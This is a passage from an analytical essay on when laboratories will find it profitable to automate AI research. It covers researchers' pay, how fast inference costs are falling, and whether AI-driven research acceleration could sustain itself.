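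Li and colleagues cite work by Autor and Thompson, who find that when automation removes only the easier part of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so wages rise and fewer people are employed. Removing the expert part has the opposite effect. Agents that write routine code and monitor training runs but leave people to choose the experiments would fit the first pattern, with higher pay for fewer senior researchers, though the number might not fall at a laboratory that is expanding quickly.

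Replacing junior staff also does harm later, because today's senior researchers learned their judgement by doing junior work. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of its main technical support channels. Anthropic found that some of its employees worked less with colleagues as they worked more with Claude, and that some wondered whether they would eventually automate themselves out of a job. New people learned partly by talking with colleagues. A single laboratory has little reason to pay for this training if its rivals can hire the people it trains, so the industry could end up with too few experienced researchers even if each laboratory's hiring made sense for that laboratory.

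That shortage would matter less if agents learned to judge research as well as senior people do. OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than agents at recognising promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and writing. They complain about "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

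Some early evidence supports that doubt. Gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared the next steps chosen by models and by people in research sessions. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is much easier than choosing a project that will occupy a team and thousands of chips for months, and whose outcome may take as long to judge. Senior researchers' pay depends largely on those bigger choices, because the shortage of experiment slots makes small differences in judgement very valuable. An agent that made those choices better than the laboratory's leaders would threaten the highest salaries first, even if it still needed an engineer to get its code working.

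## How much sooner high pay makes automated research worthwhile

The more a worker costs, the more an employer can afford to pay for an agent that does the same work. Automation should therefore become profitable first in well-paid jobs, and few jobs pay as well as AI research. If so, laboratories could hand research over to agents while agents are still expensive, well before other companies hand over ordinary office work.

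Suppose an office worker costs $60 an hour and an AI researcher costs $600. An agent that does an hour's worth of either person's work for $300 would cost the office five times as much as its worker, but would cost the laboratory half as much as its researcher. The laboratory may also get the agent for less, because it pays the running cost of its own model while the office pays the API price. If the running cost is a third of the API price, the laboratory can afford an agent with an API price of $1,800 for an hour's worth of work, 30 times what the office can afford. This discount disappears if customers would have bought the same tokens, because the laboratory gives up that revenue by using them itself.

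Higher pay could make research automatable without any improvement in the agents. Cunningham and colleagues count R&D as automatable only if AI can match human researchers at the same cost, so an agent that is slightly too expensive to meet that definition would meet it if researchers' pay rose enough.

### The lead time in years

How much sooner the expensive work becomes worth automating depends on how quickly agents get cheaper. Let c be today's cost of an agent doing an hour's worth of somebody's work, and suppose this cost falls by a factor d every year. After t years it is c ÷ d^t. It matches a wage of w dollars an hour after

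t = ln(c ÷ w) ÷ ln d

For work paid W times as much, replace w with Ww. Subtracting the second date from the first gives the lead time:

ln W ÷ ln d

The lead doesn't depend on the starting cost c, which cancels out. If an agent costs $6,000 for an hour's worth of work today and its price falls tenfold a year, it matches the researcher's $600 after one year and the office worker's $60 after two, a lead of one year. The table gives the lead in years for other values. These figures are illustrative arithmetic, not estimates from a published study.

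| Pay compared with other work | Price falls 13-fold a year | 10-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.67-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 times | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 30 times | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| 100 times | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 9.0 |

Pay matters more when inference prices fall slowly, because it then takes longer for an agent that is cheaper than a highly paid researcher to become cheaper than a lower-paid one. When prices fall quickly, even very large differences in pay change the date by only a few years. Doubling researchers' pay makes automation worthwhile about four months sooner if prices fall tenfold a year, and about eight months sooner if they fall threefold.

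The formula assumes that the price falls at a steady rate, that relative pay stays the same, that both jobs need the same agent for the same amount of work, and that the agent can already do both. If the checker earns as much as the person the agent replaces, and checking takes less time than the agent saves, then checking the results delays both dates equally and doesn't change the lead.

### How fast prices are falling

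Estimates of d differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on benchmarks by multiplying the tokens used by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, work paid ten times as much becomes profitable to automate 1 to 1.4 years sooner.

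The price of reaching a given level of performance fell fastest at the highest levels. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. If the price of running research agents falls at the faster rate, paying researchers ten times as much makes automating their work worthwhile only eight months sooner.

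Some of the fall in API prices comes from competition between sellers, which doesn't make a laboratory's own model cheaper to run. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell at lower margins because anyone can run them. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about a threefold annual reduction to better algorithms. That rate is a better guide for a laboratory whose chips aren't getting cheaper, and it implies that tenfold pay makes automated research worthwhile 2.1 years sooner. If chip rents rose by 30% a year, the laboratory's cost would fall only 2.3-fold a year, and the lead would be about 2.8 years.

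Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the cost of a given task falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It responds to Toby Ord's argument that recent training methods improve models mainly by letting them produce longer outputs, so every use stays expensive. Epoch AI accepts that the first model to do a hard task can be expensive, but expects the cost to drop quickly. At the fast end of its range, a job that costs $50,000 when an agent first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

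One of its examples concerns FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

The trend could slow if models need some minimum size to work well as agents, which would limit how cheap they can become. Much of the saving comes from distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of dependable work may have fallen less than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

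In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level across models, reasoning settings and token budgets (Zhu, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*).

Zhu's own estimate of the rate of price decline is much lower. It uses 21,024 posted prices and adjusts the price per token for each model's capability on benchmarks. The adjusted price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, so d was about 1.67 and tenfold pay would make automated research worthwhile 4.5 years sooner. The 95% range for the annual fall is 10% to 59%. A 10% fall would give a lead of more than 20 years, and a 59% fall would give 2.6 years. All of the decline came in 2025, and the adjusted price was roughly flat from January to July 2026.

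Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while a laboratory can choose the cheapest one that is capable enough. But this explains only part of the difference between Zhu's estimate and the others, because the lowest price for a fairly capable model in the same data fell 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level of capability.

The price per token also doesn't reflect changes in how many tokens a task takes. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token nearly tripled while the cost of the result fell by two thirds. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't determine whether it had risen or fallen, because the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026. The November revision of the paper therefore withdraws an earlier per-task result.

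The cost of a finished result matters more than the price of a token to a laboratory deciding whether to automate a task, so the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Epoch AI are more relevant. They suggest that automation becomes worthwhile roughly one to three years sooner when researchers are paid ten times as much, with the larger differences applying if chips stay scarce. None of these estimates measures the price of research work itself.

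### What high pay cannot buy

High pay doesn't make automated research worthwhile any sooner if no agent can do the work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for employees.

When a model gains a new ability, how much sooner high pay makes automation worthwhile depends on the model's initial price. The table uses the same two workers and assumes the price falls tenfold each year.

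| First price of an hour's worth of work | Worthwhile for the $600 researcher | Worthwhile for the $60 office worker | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | At once | At once | None |
| $200 | At once | After 6 months | 6 months |
| $6,000 | After 1 year | After 2 years | 1 year |

The formula's full lead applies only if agents cost more than even the higher wage when they first become able to do the work. If they already cost less than the lower wage at that point, high pay doesn't affect when automation becomes worthwhile.

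Most agent work seems to fit the $20 row. At Redwood's cost ratio of about 3%, agents are much cheaper than people on ordinary wages, even after adding the cost of failures. High pay has therefore probably had little effect so far on which tasks agents take over. It matters more for work at the limit of a model's ability, such as hard mathematical problems that need many expensive attempts.

This could change if new abilities become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best models on the same benchmarks cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. If a cost ratio of 3% tripled every year, it would pass 100% in just over three years. Redwood found no such rise across successive models, so this is only a possibility. Chip shortages could also raise costs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage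 will raise the price of the most capable models, while cheaper ones will soon match today's best. Well-paid researchers would then be among the few people whose work justified the price of the newest agents.

### Saved wages and saved time

A laboratory that spends most of its money on compute would save only a limited amount by replacing all its researchers with agents. At MiniMax, staff account for about a quarter of spending on staff and research compute. If agents did all their work for free and the company spent the savings on chips, it would have about a third more research compute. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, or by a third about every two and a half months.

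Getting results sooner can be worth much more than the researcher's pay. Suppose a researcher paid $1.2 million a year would need 50 weeks to find a method that saves 0.01% of Anthropic's compute, or about $4 million a year. If agents found it in 10 weeks, the company would save an extra $3.1 million, assuming that a better method replaces it on the same date either way. Anthropic could then afford to spend up to $4.3 million on the agents. In the lead-time formula, this has the same effect as multiplying her pay by 3.6, which brings automation forward by more than nine months if prices fall fivefold a year.

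Agents can save time even when they work no faster than people. An agent that runs all week works 168 hours, compared with a person's 40, and a laboratory can run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models. A laboratory with 1% of the lower number would have 330,000 agents, far more than the researchers it could hire at any salary.

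Work that agents can't speed up still limits this benefit. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* cites this effect, known as Amdahl's law. If training runs take four weeks of a ten-week project and agents do everything else 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over four weeks.

Competition gives laboratories another reason to value speed. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies have a strong incentive to automate research because the first to do so could gain a decisive advantage. A laboratory with that goal might use agents even if they cost more than its researchers, and the researchers' pay would then have little influence on when it automates.

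It's hard to tell from outside whether laboratories care more about speed or saving on wages, since either motive would lead them to buy agents. Continued hiring fits speed better, because a company that mainly wanted to save on wages would have little reason to nearly triple its headcount in a year, as Anthropic did, though that total includes many jobs outside research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also emphasises speed in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), writing that AI has automated a major component of AI R&D and made the people who work on it faster.

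### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

High pay can lead a laboratory to rely on agents sooner, but it doesn't determine how much each new model speeds up work on the next. If that speedup is large enough, progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Acceleration sustains itself if

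(return to research effort) × (gain in research effort per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research effort is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both tripled each year, so the return is 1. They estimate that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points, and assume that an equal improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds as many. Each point must therefore increase research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

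Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had multiplied their output by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, the total gain would have had to be more than ninefold.

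Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a 9% gain per point would multiply research effort by about 3.3 each year, and a 15% gain would multiply it by about 7.

The 9% per point is probably too high as an average over the period. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a speedup in staff's work raises research effort by less than the speedup itself because labour is only one input. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

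The return may also have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain and the first eight none of it, the recent return would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, and plausible changes to a single input can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But if algorithmic efficiency triples while research effort grows fivefold, perhaps because laboratories use so many more agents, the threshold rises to about 23%.

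The calculation also assumes that better algorithms keep helping when a laboratory stops adding chips. Some improvements help mainly at large scale, so agents might discover algorithms that the laboratory lacks the training compute to use. Progress could then stall even if each point of capability raised research effort by more than 15%.
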